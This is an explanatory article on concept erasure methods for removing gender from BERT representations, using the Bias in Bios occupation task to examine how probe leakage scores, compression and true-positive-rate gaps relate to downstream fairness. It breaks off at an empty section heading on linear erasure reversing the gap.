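# Probe Leakage and Downstream Fairness After Concept Erasure

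## Erasing an attribute and testing the result on biographies

Concept erasure methods edit a machine learning model's internal representations so that a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, cannot be predicted from them. Researchers use these methods to find out which information a model depends on and to make automated decisions fairer, reasoning that a classifier without access to gender cannot discriminate by it. They usually check the erasure by training a second classifier to recover the attribute and seeing whether it fails. However, the decisions that affect people come from the first classifier, which might, for example, sort candidates by profession for a recruiter. Much of the research on how the results of this check relate to the fairness of those decisions uses a single task, predicting a person's occupation from a short online biography.

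### From a biography to an occupation

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) sets up the task and illustrates it with the biography of an invented nurse, Nancy Lee. The first sentence names her profession. The rest mentions a degree with honours from Lehigh University in 1998 and years of work in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. The researchers remove the first sentence, and a classifier has to predict the correct answer, "nurse", from the remaining text.

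A modern classifier does this in two stages. First, an encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, called its representation. In many of the experiments the encoder is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and the list has 768 entries. No single entry has an obvious meaning, but texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. A task head then turns the list into a prediction. The head is often a single linear layer, which holds one weight per entry for each occupation. It multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results to get the occupation's score. The occupation with the highest score is the prediction. If training went well, Nancy Lee's representation scores highest on "nurse".

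Gender is the protected attribute in this task, a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. BERT was not trained to record gender, but words such as "she" and "Nancy" in Nancy Lee's biography leave traces of it in the vector. To measure these traces, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts gender from the same vectors. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) found that a linear probe on BERT's vectors predicted gender correctly for 99.32% of biographies, compared with 53.52% for always guessing the larger group.

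### The Bias in Bios dataset

The original dataset holds 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with a name, followed by "is a" and an occupation title. They kept the twenty-eight most frequent occupations and removed duplicates. The median biography is 72 tokens long. Because people usually write such biographies about themselves in the third person, the researchers inferred gender from the pronouns instead of asking the subjects. They acknowledge that a binary label simplifies gender and leaves out people who do not fit it.

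Some of the pages have since gone offline, and later papers use slightly smaller copies. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used 393,423 biographies. LabHC's copy of *Bias in Bios* on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face is 53.9% male and 46.1% female, so a probe that always predicts "man" is right about 54% of the time. The dataset is still a standard test. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses it to evaluate a new eraser, and *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) uses it to audit models for recruitment software.

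The occupations range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and almost all of them skew towards one gender. A classifier can widen this imbalance, as it did for surgeons. Of every 1,000 surgeons in the test portion, 146 are women. A simple classifier that records only which words occur in a biography correctly identified 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men, or about 80 women and 606 men. Women therefore make up 11.6% of the surgeons it found, compared with 14.6% of all surgeons in the test portion, so a recruiter who relied on it would start with a pool even more male than the profession.

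De-Arteaga and colleagues found that this difference in recognition rates, the true-positive-rate gap, correlates with the share of women in an occupation. The correlation coefficient was 0.85 for the word-occurrence classifier, 0.86 for one that averages word vectors, and 0.82 for a recurrent neural network. The fewer women an occupation has, the worse the classifiers tend to do on its women relative to its men. Explicit gender words are part of the cause. When the researchers removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles for those of the other gender, the predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier.

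De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to remove gender from the text by deleting each subject's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs", a step they call scrubbing. Occupation accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps shrank, but the three correlations fell only to 0.74, 0.71 and 0.74.

The scrubbed text still held information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, which hides the candidates but not the sound of their shoes. They showed this with a sample that had equal numbers of men and women in each of twenty-one occupations, so that a classifier could not do well by working out the occupation and guessing its majority gender. A word-occurrence classifier predicted gender from the scrubbed biographies with 65.5% accuracy and a neural network with 68.2%, compared with 50% for chance. Words such as "husband",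 "mother" and "women" still gave some indication of gender after the pronouns were removed.

In their analysis, after the pronouns were removed, the occupation network put more weight on the word "women" for every occupation, including those where the gap was close to zero. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what drives a prediction, but these suggest that a classifier can use gender information without recognising men's and women's occupations at different rates.

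### Removing the linear signal

Too many ordinary words correlate with gender for anyone to delete them all, so concept erasure edits the encoder's output vector instead of the text, before the vector reaches the head. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes the common post-hoc setting, in which the encoder stays fixed and the eraser's designer need not know what task the vectors will be used for.

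The best-understood methods target only linear probes. They aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions, and the condition must hold for every convex loss, including the standard ones for linear and logistic regression. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that a set of vectors is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean vector. For gender, the average of the women's vectors must equal the average of the men's.

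An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of the vector has zero covariance with gender. Let z be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let p be the share of women. Then for coordinate i,

Cov(xᵢ, z) = p(1 − p) × (mean of xᵢ among women − mean of xᵢ among men),

which is zero only if the two means agree.

If women and men have the same average vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than the constant guess. A linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score for the group's average vector. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over the group is at least as large as the loss at that average score. The classifier can therefore do no better than it would if every woman's vector equaled the women's mean and every man's equaled the men's. When the two means are equal, all of these vectors would be identical, so the classifier could not distinguish women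 from men. Conversely, when the means differ, some linear classifier achieves a lower cross-entropy loss than the constant guess.

Two groups can meet this condition by sharing a centre but still differ in spread or shape, which a nonlinear probe can exploit. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues erased gender from a set of word vectors until a linear probe was right only about half the time, but a small neural network still scored above 90%. He, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser, so it may not hold for new data.

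Two earlier methods used search to try to achieve guardedness. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out*, trains a linear gender classifier, removes each vector's component along the direction the classifier used, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), from the 2022 paper, trains a linear gender predictor against a projection that can remove only a fixed number of directions.

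RLACE removes far fewer directions than INLP. On BERT's biography vectors, compressed to 300 dimensions, RLACE lowered the probe's accuracy from 99.32% to 52.48% by removing one direction. Removing INLP's first direction lowered it only to 98.98%, and INLP needed about a hundred directions. Removing that many reduced the accuracy of occupation prediction from 79.14% to 71.94%, while removing RLACE's single direction reduced it to 78.86%.

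LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the search with a formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[x])

Here x is the original vector and r(x) is the erased one. E[x] is the mean vector over everyone in the dataset, and subtracting it centres the data. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales and decorrelates the coordinates so that the data vary equally in every direction. P projects the whitened vector onto the directions that covary with the attribute; for two genders there is only one. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, undoes the whitening. These steps give the part of the vector that carries the linear signal about gender, and the formula subtracts it from x.

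With two groups, erasure moves every vector parallel to the line joining the women's mean and the men's mean. The distance depends on how strongly the vector leans towards one group, after allowing for correlations among the coordinates. Nancy Lee's vector would typically move some way towards the men's side, and most men's vectors would move the other way. Both group means end up exactly at the overall mean.

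Many other transformations would also equalise the means, including the useless one that maps every vector to zero. Guardedness determines which directions a transformation must cancel, but not where the points end up. Among the transformations that achieve it, Belrose and colleagues choose the one that minimises the average squared distance between old and new vectors. The orthogonal projections of INLP and RLACE generally move the data further than necessary. In 2026, Saillenfest still considers LEACE the state of the art for linear erasure and describes nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

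Even the smallest edit that erases an attribute can remove useful information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a system that screens CVs. Some professions are strongly correlated with gender in real data, so the direction that separates women from men also helps to separate nurses from surgeons, and erasing it can make the system worse at screening.

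### Three users of an erased vector

An operator who wants to keep a working occupation classifier freezes its head, so the weights stay as they were before erasure and only the inputs change. Holstege and colleagues note that this is often the only practical choice with language models, because retraining the last layer takes more computation or data than most people have.

A developer who wants accurate occupation predictions and has no interest in bringing gender back trains a new head on the erased vectors. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues recommend retraining in this way, keeping the encoder and eraser fixed and refitting only the last layer, since the erasure may have damaged the old one.

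An attacker wants the attribute itself and will train whatever probe recovers it. He et al. describe a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. A participating site knows from its own records which of its patients had a chest tube. It could use those records to train a probe and infer whether other sites' patients had one.

The operator and the developer can get quite different results from the same eraser. Holstege and colleagues prove that if a developer refits a linear head without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), all projections that cancel the same directions lead to identical predictions. LEACE's small edit therefore doesn't help the developer, but it can matter a good deal to the operator, who applies the old weights to the edited vectors. Belrose and colleagues tried both kinds of head on the biographies and found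 a different gender gap for each.

A probe score measures how well an attacker could recover the erased attribute, at least with the kind of probe used. It is much less clear whether an operator or a developer who learns that a gender probe now does no better than guessing can infer anything about how many female surgeons their classifier will miss. The developers of these erasure methods have acknowledged this uncertainty. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues write that hiding gender from a classifier does not in general amount to equal opportunity, which requires the classifier to recognise the same share of men and women in each occupation, though the two went together in their experiments. Two years later, with a more precise eraser, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues called the connection between gender prediction and the gap in those shares "not clear cut".

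## What a probe score and a true-positive-rate gap each measure

The connection between a probe score and a true-positive-rate gap is hard to establish partly because they describe different groups of people. A probe score usually covers everyone in the dataset, while a true-positive-rate gap compares the women and men within one occupation. Researchers also calculate each measure in several ways, and the choice can change which of two erasers appears to work better.

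### Accuracy and log loss

The simplest measure of leakage is the probe's accuracy. *MANCE* (2026), which introduces an eraser of the same name, subtracts the baseline of always guessing the larger group:

leakage = probe accuracy − share of the larger group

Probe accuracy below the baseline can also reveal gender. With two equal groups, if a probe is reliably right only 30% of the time, reversing its answers makes it right 70% of the time. *MANCE* therefore compares erasers by their absolute distance from the baseline.

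Log loss, unlike accuracy, takes the probe's confidence into account. If the probe assigns probability q to a person's actual gender, the loss for that person is −log₂ q bits, and the probe's score is the average loss over everyone. The loss is 0 bits for a certain and correct answer, 1 bit for an even guess, and 6.6 bits when the probe gives the right answer a probability of 1%. When 53.7% of the people are men, a constant guess based on the group proportions has an average loss of 0.996 bits. Leakage is the amount by which the probe's average loss is lower than that figure.

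Accuracy and log loss can give opposite impressions. Take a dataset with equal numbers of women and men, and a probe that gives probability ½ + Δ to the correct gender of every person. Its accuracy is 100% for any positive Δ, but its loss is

−log₂(½ + Δ) = 1 − log₂(1 + 2Δ)

With Δ = 0.01, the loss is 0.971 bits, only 0.029 bits better than the constant guess. The probe still classifies everyone's gender correctly, although its loss suggests that the vectors contain almost no information about gender. Accuracy is the better guide here, because anyone can round probabilities near 0.5 to 0 or 1. During training, a logistic probe would normally push its probabilities towards 0 or 1 by scaling up its weights, unless regularisation or early stopping prevented it. A loss close to that of the constant guess is therefore good evidence of erasure only if no probe of the same kind could have reached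 a lower loss. Linear guardedness requires that no linear probe can do so.

Accuracy can also miss leakage that shows up in the loss. Suppose a group is 75% men, and the vectors divide it into two halves, one 60% male and the other 90% male. "Man" is the best guess in both halves, so the most accurate probe scores 75%, the same as the baseline. But a probe that gives the right probability in each half has a loss of 0.720 bits, compared with 0.811 for a constant guess of 75%. This matters little for the biographies as a whole, where the genders are nearly balanced, but it would matter for a probe trained only on surgeons.

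### Compression

Both scores depend on how much training data the probe had, and a large probe with enough data can memorise its training data. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, for example, Voita and Titov (2020) trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model, and another to predict tags assigned to words at random. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better than parts of speech.

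Their alternative asks how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The better the vectors predict the labels, and the fewer examples a probe needs to find the pattern, the shorter the message. For gender, their online code works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed, and divide the dataset into blocks.
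2. The sender transmits the genders in the first block uncompressed, at one bit each.
3. Both sides train a probe on the genders sent so far. Because they use the same data and seed, they get identical probes.
4. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block. Each gender costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave it, which is the log loss again.
5. Both sides retrain on all the data sent so far, and repeat the process until the last block.

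With n people, K classes and a first block of t₁ people, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K + (the log loss, in bits, of each later block under the probe trained on the blocks before it)

and compression compares it with sending everything uncompressed:

compression = n log₂ K / L

Suppose 1,000 biographies are split into blocks that end at the 100th, 200th, 400th and 1,000th. The first block takes 100 bits. If the successive probes then use 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 bits per biography, the later blocks take 70, 100 and 180 bits. The total is 450 bits and the compression is 2.2. A probe that learns more slowly, using 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5 bits per biography, takes 655 bits in total and gets a compression of 1.5, even if it eventually reaches the same accuracy.

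In the ELMo experiment, the random tags needed 302 kilobits and the real tags needed 173, so codelength ranked them correctly. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the tags incorrectly in eight, while codelength ranked them correctly in all ten.

Another method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier findings that the variational code often gives much looser estimates than the online code, although Voita and Titov found that the two agreed on their language tasks.

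*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) applies the online code to gender with a linear probe. The first block, 2% of the data, is always sent uncompressed, so even a perfect probe could not exceed a compression of 50. Vectors without gender information give a compression of about 1, or less if the probe makes confident mistakes on new people. But compression is measured against one bit per person, whatever the group proportions, so an unbalanced attribute can score well above 1 without any leakage. If 90% of the people were men, giving everyone a 90% probability of being a man would yield a compression of about 2.

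Saillenfest and Lemberger report the codelength itself, so in their results a higher number means better erasure. On the biographies, one version of their own method, LEOPARD, did better than an older nonlinear eraser called FaRM on probe accuracy but worse on codelength. A probe predicted gender with 54.1% accuracy after LEOPARD and 58.8% after FaRM, but the codelength was 193.5 kilobits for LEOPARD and 236.9 for FaRM. This may be because FaRM makes gender slower to learn but leaves more of it for a probe with plenty of data to find.

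### The choice of probe

A probe that succeeds on new people shows that the vectors contain information about gender, but if it fails, a different kind of probe might still succeed. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) erased gender from BERT's biography vectors with a nonlinear method, then tried three kinds of probe on the result, against a baseline of 53.7%.

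| Probe | How it guesses | Gender accuracy | Above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | Draws a smooth, curved boundary | 54.3% | 0.6 points |
| Neural network with four layers | Combines the coordinates in several steps | 55.6% | 1.9 points |
| Nearest neighbours | Takes a vote among the most similar vectors | 56.8% | 3.1 points |

All three results are close to the baseline, but the nearest-neighbour probe detected five times as much leakage as the support vector machine. The ranking changed on a set of tweets whose dialect labels stand in for race, where the neural network did best and the nearest-neighbour probe scored slightly below the baseline. For their main results, Simai and colleagues train a network with five hidden layers three times from different starting weights and report the highest accuracy. They warn that a network with one hidden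 layer, as was common in earlier work, would understate the leakage.

They also tested for dependence without a probe, using a statistic that is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are completely independent. The test detects dependence when the statistic's value in a sample is too large to be chance. They drew twenty samples from each of two tweet datasets. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected dependence in the erased vectors. With 5,000, it did so in thirteen samples from one dataset and ten from the other. On the original vectors, 1,000 tweets were enough every time. Erasure had left a faint signal that takes thousands of examples to find, so attackers with small and large datasets could reach different conclusions about the same vectors.

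### Probes that learn occupation along with gender

The problem with a strong probe is that it may not be responding to gender itself. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider vectors with two coordinates, one for profession and one for gender. An ideal gender probe would use only the gender coordinate, but they prove that a probe may also use the profession coordinate, even when gender alone would give perfect accuracy.

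The proof concerns probes that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. If profession correlates with gender among those points, tilting the boundary slightly towards profession increases the distance, so training tilts it. An eraser such as INLP then removes the tilted direction, which takes out some of the profession signal and mixes the rest with gender. A frozen head that used only profession, and was therefore fair, now receives a profession coordinate that also carries gender information.

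To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers to ignore the attribute by using only examples that all shared one value of it. INLP should have had no effect on these classifiers. One of them judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and INLP removed information about negation words. Whenever the task and the attribute were correlated in the data, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. In two Twitter tasks, with the author's gender or race as the attribute, accuracy fell below 60%. Even when they stopped INLP as soon as accuracy began to drop, a classifier in an artificial task came to rely on an attribute it had previously ignored. Changing that attribute in the text moved its predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points.

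Kumar and colleagues also examined adversarial training, which trains an encoder to perform the task while making the attribute hard for a probe to predict. In the contradiction task, probe accuracy leveled off well above 50%, at roughly the accuracy of predicting the attribute from the task label alone. A probe would reach that accuracy even if the encoder had completely removed the attribute, because the task features still predict it. But the same accuracy can occur when the encoder has kept the attribute, and they prove that two encoders can have identical probe scores even though only one has removed it.

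They recommend looking at the classifier's predictions instead. Their spuriousness score uses the people who go against the correlation, such as female surgeons and male nurses:

spuriousness = |1 − A / A*|

A is the classifier's accuracy on these people, and A* is the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the attribute.

The proofs rest on simplified vectors and cover only INLP and adversarial training. The claim that other probe-based methods fail in similar ways is a conjecture. Later erasers such as LEACE avoid part of the problem by working from group averages instead of training a probe. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) describes a related method, mean projection, which removes the direction between the two group means. Its developers argued that it disturbs the data less than INLP does. Both LEACE and mean projection can still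 remove information about occupation, as in the CV-screening example from Holstege and colleagues. Their own eraser keeps task information while preserving linear guardedness, and they note that earlier attempts to keep that information had given up guardedness.

These improvements to erasers do little to answer the objection to the probe score. Despite the objection, the score is still a fair measure of privacy, because an attacker who infers from someone's occupation that she is probably a woman has learned something about her gender. The score is much weaker evidence that a classifier relies on gender.

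### The gap in each occupation and over all of them

The true-positive-rate (TPR) gap for an occupation is the share of its women whom the classifier recognises minus the same share for its men:

gap(y) = P(prediction is y | woman, occupation is y) − P(prediction is y | man, occupation is y)

A positive gap favours women and a negative one favours men. The table shows an invented classifier for three occupations.

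| Occupation | Women | Recognised | Men | Recognised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 900 | 810 (90%) | 100 | 70 (70%) | +0.20 |
| Teacher | 600 | 480 (80%) | 400 | 320 (80%) | 0 |
| Surgeon | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 600 (75%) | −0.15 |

The average gap is only 0.017, because the gaps for nurses and surgeons nearly cancel. Researchers therefore usually report the root mean square (RMS). They square each gap, average the squares and take the square root:

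RMS gap = √[(0.20² + 0² + 0.15²) / 3] = 0.144

Orgad and colleagues instead add up the absolute gaps, which gives 0.35. Both versions weight every occupation equally, so in *Bias in Bios* the 1,406 rappers count as much as the far more numerous professors.

The correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation shows whether a classifier's errors follow the existing imbalance, while the RMS gap measures how large the gaps are. In the example, the shares are 90%, 60% and 20%, and the correlation is 0.99, which means the classifier does relatively better on whichever gender dominates the occupation. If every gap shrank to a tenth of its size, the RMS gap would fall to 0.014 but the correlation would stay at 0.99. Large gaps can also have a correlation near zero if they do not follow the share of women.

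### Sampling error and levelling down

A rate measured on a few people is imprecise. If a classifier recognises a share T of n people, the standard error of that share is √[T(1 − T)/n], and the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors. Orgad and colleagues set aside a quarter of the biographies for testing, which would leave about 350 rappers. If 35 of them were women, and the classifier recognised 60% of these women and 75% of the men, the gap would be −0.15 with a standard error of 0.086, giving a 95% interval from about −0.32 to +0.02. The classifier might then miss women more often than men by as much as 32 percentage points, or recognise both equally often. For the nearly 30,000 professors in such a test set, the interval would extend only about one percentage point either way if the genders were roughly balanced.

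These errors do not cancel in the RMS gap, because squaring makes them all positive. If just one of the twenty-eight occupations had an error as large as the one for rappers, a perfectly fair classifier would have an RMS gap of about 0.016. Orgad and colleagues also discard test biographies until each occupation has equal numbers of women and men. This does not change the expected rates, but it would leave only 35 male rappers and raise the standard error to 0.11. For an ordinary model, they found a correlation of 0.76 between gap and share of women, with a spread of 0.07 over ten random seeds. A small change in such a figure after erasure may therefore be noise.

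Even a real fall in the gap may help nobody. The gap for surgeons in the example closes if the classifier recognises 150 of the women instead of 120. It also closes if the classifier recognises 480 of the men instead of 600, which harms the men without helping the women. This is called levelling down. At the extreme, a classifier that labels everyone a professor has a gap of zero in every occupation but is correct only about 30% of the time.

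Strong erasure may have a similar effect. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiments, the strongest nonlinear erasers roughly halved the RMS gap, from 0.156 to between 0.065 and 0.082, but occupation accuracy fell from 79.5% to between 51% and 56%. These results are consistent with levelling down, but confirming it would require separate true-positive rates for women and men.

### Demographic parity, separation and sufficiency

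The TPR gap reflects only how often the classifier correctly identifies people's occupations. It does not reflect whether the classifier mistakes a female surgeon for a dentist or a nurse, or how many people it wrongly labels as surgeons. Other criteria cover more of the classifier's behaviour.

Demographic parity, also called independence, requires the classifier to give each prediction to women and men at the same rate, whatever their actual occupations:

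P(prediction is y | woman) = P(prediction is y | man)

In the example, a perfect classifier would label 53% of the women as nurses but only 8% of the men. It would badly violate demographic parity but have no TPR gap. Published scores are hard to compare because Saillenfest and Lemberger add up the differences over all occupations, while Simai and colleagues average them over the possible labels. With twenty-eight occupations, a score of 0.57 by the first method is about 0.02 by the second.

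Separation requires predictions to be independent of gender among people with the same actual occupation. Equal opportunity, a TPR gap of zero, requires this only for correct predictions. Separation also requires the same distribution of mistakes for each gender, so a classifier that mislabels female surgeons as nurses and male surgeons as dentists violates it even if the TPR gap is zero.

Sufficiency requires that, among people who receive the same prediction, actual occupation is independent of gender. Suppose the classifier in the example labels 160 women and 640 men as surgeons, including the 120 women and 600 men it identifies correctly. The label is then right for 75% of these women and 94% of these men, so sufficiency fails, and a recruiter should trust the label less for women.

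Orgad and colleagues measure all three criteria on the classifier's probabilities instead of its final choices. This can reveal a difference that the TPR gap does not show, for example if the classifier has the same true-positive rate for women and men but gives the correct label a much lower probability for women.

### Everyone at once or one occupation at a time

Researchers usually measure leakage over the whole dataset, and for this reason alone it can be positive when every TPR gap is zero. For instance, an encoder could give all nurses in the example one vector, all teachers another and all surgeons a third. Women and men in the same occupation would then have identical vectors, so any head would treat them identically and every TPR gap would be zero. But a probe could guess "woman" for the nurses and teachers and "man" for the surgeons. It would be right for 2,300 of the 3,000 people,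 or 77%, compared with 57% for always guessing "woman". Leakage would be 20 points even though the vectors encode only occupation.

Demographic parity also pools everyone, and it is much more closely linked to leakage. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that if equally large groups of women and men receive a prediction at rates that differ by more than 2ε, one can guess gender from that prediction with an accuracy above ½ + ε. No such rule connects overall leakage to the TPR gap.

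Pooling occupations can also hide a difference between women and men. If female nurses lie to one side of male nurses, and female surgeons lie to the opposite side of male surgeons, the two shifts can cancel in the overall averages. A linear probe may then detect no difference even though women and men remain distinguishable within each occupation. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) applied earlier nonlinear erasers to the biographies, trained a nonlinear probe on the erased vectors and plotted the probe's internal representations. Women and men still formed distinguishable groups within each occupation.

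A researcher can train a separate probe for each occupation to measure leakage among the same people used to compute the gap. Kumar and colleagues train a separate probe for each task label when they need a probe that cannot exploit the task. The drawback is again that there would be very little data for an occupation such as rapper.

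## Why hiding the attribute does not guarantee equal true positive rates

Researchers often present fairer decisions as a natural result of erasure. Saillenfest and Lemberger, for example, call fairness in downstream classifiers a direct application of the technique, and they measure it by the TPR gap. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The representation carries no information about gender.
2. Predictions made from the representation therefore carry no information about gender.
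3. The classifier therefore recognises the same share of the women and the men in each occupation.

The second step is correct if the first holds in full, meaning that the vectors have exactly the same distribution for women as for men. The head computes its prediction from the vector alone, so its predictions then also have the same distribution for both groups, whichever head the developer chooses. The classifier therefore satisfies demographic parity. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for an approximate version of this guarantee. It learns representations for which, with high probability, the gap in demographic parity stays below a chosen limit in every downstream prediction, but the limit does not apply to true positive rates.

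Linear guardedness equalises only the two genders' average vectors, so a head that applies a threshold can still select one gender more often than the other.

The third step can fail even when the first two hold, because a classifier can select two groups at the same overall rate and still have different true positive rates for them.

### Groups with different base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members who belong to the class. Suppose there are 200 men and 200 women, with base rates of 80% and 20%, and the classifier selects exactly half of each group. The encoder might pass on a single bit, 1 for "select" and 0 for "reject". Each value is equally common in both groups, so no probe could predict gender from the bit better than guessing.

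Of the 200 men, 160 belong to the class, but the classifier selects only 100. Even if all 100 belong, the true positive rate is 100/160, or 0.625. Of the 200 women, only 40 belong, and the classifier also selects 100. It can therefore select all 40, for a true positive rate of 1.0, along with 60 women outside the class. The gap in true positive rates is then 0.375 in favour of women, although the representation contains no information about gender.

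To close this gap, the classifier would have to pass over 15 of the 40 women in the class and select 75 women from outside it instead of 60. A head trained for accuracy would not do this, because it would raise the error rate for women from 30% to 45% without benefiting any man.

The rates are linked by an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. Let p_w and p_m be the base rates of women and men, and let the false positive rate (FPR) be the share of people outside the class whom the classifier wrongly selects. With every gap measured as women minus men,

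selection gap = p_w × TPR gap + (1 − p_w) × FPR gap + (p_w − p_m) × (TPR of men − FPR of men)

In the example, this is 0 = 0.2 × 0.375 + 0.8 × 0.375 − 0.6 × 0.625. The last term is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier selects men in the class no more often than other men. Otherwise, a selection gap of zero requires a TPR gap, an FPR gap or both.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a general version for representations. If base rates differ, and the features have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and within each class, then they carry no information about the class. They also show how much unfairness a useful classifier must allow. In either group,

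|TPR − FPR| ≤ (selection gap + the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps) / difference in base rates

where all the gaps are absolute values. In the example, the right side is 0.375/0.6 = 0.625, and both groups reach exactly that value, so no classifier could be more informative with gaps this small. Smola and Smola tested three kinds of fair encoder on income and reoffending data. All of them obeyed the bound, but most fell well below it, which means they lost more information about the class than they had to.

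The identity also implies that when fewer women than men belong to the class, the last term is negative for any useful classifier, so at least one of the other gaps must favour women. Occupation classifiers tend to have the opposite bias and miss women in occupations where women are scarce. Erasure may therefore shrink the TPR gap at first by counteracting this bias, but nothing guarantees that the gap will stop at zero.

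Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derive a lower bound on the errors a classifier makes when it selects both groups at the same rate. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its selection rate. If 80% of men belong to the class and the classifier selects 50% of men, it must be wrong about at least 30% of them. When both groups have the same selection rate, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference in base rates. The example meets this bound exactly, with a 30% error rate in each group and a 60-point difference in base rates. If the classifier satisfies demographic parity only approximately, the bound falls by the gap between the selection rates. The result holds for every encoder and head in a task with two classes, but it does not determine how the errors divide into missed members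 and false selections. In the example, the groups have equal error rates but very different true positive rates.

Zhao and Gordon also prove that giving both groups the same distribution of representations brings their error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. These conditions are restrictive because, if the representation had the same distribution in both groups and one rule determined everyone's label from it, the groups' base rates would have to be equal.

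Their experiment used 1994 US census records to predict who earned at least $50,000, as 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. They trained one network normally and others against an adversary that tried to recover gender from the last hidden layer. A fairly strong adversary reduced the selection gap from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points and raised the overall error only from 15.7% to 16.6%. The strongest one reduced the gap to 2.8 points but raised the error to 20.1%. The difference between men's and women's error rates hardly changed, from 11.5 to 11.2 points.

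Akbari and colleagues found a similar trade-off on tweets. They skewed the data so that, for example, 80% of the "happy" tweets but only 20% of the "sad" ones were in African-American English. As they increased the skew, erasing race reduced task performance more. They attribute this to the skewed sample, which gave the eraser a biased estimate of how race and the vectors are related. Zhao and Gordon's bound suggests a further cause, because full erasure must reduce accuracy if the test tweets are skewed in the same way, even when the estimate is perfect.

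### Balanced data

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, argue that the third step holds for their data. They trained classifiers on tweets for tasks such as telling positive from negative sentiment, and balanced the data so that every group had a base rate of 50%. By their lemma, if the representation carries no information about the group in this setting, true and false positive rates are each equal across groups.

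The proof starts from demographic parity. With base rates of 50%, a group's selection rate is the average of its true and false positive rates, so parity gives

TPR of women + FPR of women = TPR of men + FPR of men

Elazar and Goldberg conclude from this that the true positive rates are equal, but the equation requires only that the two gaps cancel. Suppose a classifier correctly selects 90% of the men in the class and wrongly selects 10% of the other men, while the figures for women are 70% and 30%. It selects half of each group, so a representation that consisted only of its decision would reveal nothing about gender, yet the TPR gap is −0.20. This could happen if the texts were less informative about women.

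He and colleagues give an extreme example with balanced labels, in which the representation records only whether a person's class and group labels match. This representation is independent of the group, but anyone who also knows the class can work out the group from it.

The lemma becomes correct if the classifier is also equally accurate for both groups. With balanced classes, accuracy depends only on the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If the sum and the difference of the two rates are the same for women and men, each rate must be the same for both.

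Elazar and Goldberg's experiments measure leakage instead of TPR gaps, so they do not test the lemma, but they do show how hard it is to hide the attribute. In the sentiment task, an adversary trained together with the encoder predicted race with only 49% accuracy, but a new probe trained afterwards on the same vectors reached 56%.

Hiding gender is also unnecessary in a simple case with balanced data. The representation has two coordinates, t and g. The task signal t averages +1 for people in the class and −1 for everyone else, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The other coordinate, g, is +1 for men and −1 for women. Half of the men and half of the women belong to the class.

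A probe can read gender directly from g with 100% accuracy. But gender does not help to predict the class here, so the most accurate head gives g no weight and selects everyone with t above zero. It selects 84.1% of both the women and the men in the class, so the TPR gap is zero even though leakage is at its maximum. A head trained on limited data might give g a small weight by chance, but using g would not systematically improve its accuracy.

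### When linear erasure reverses the gap

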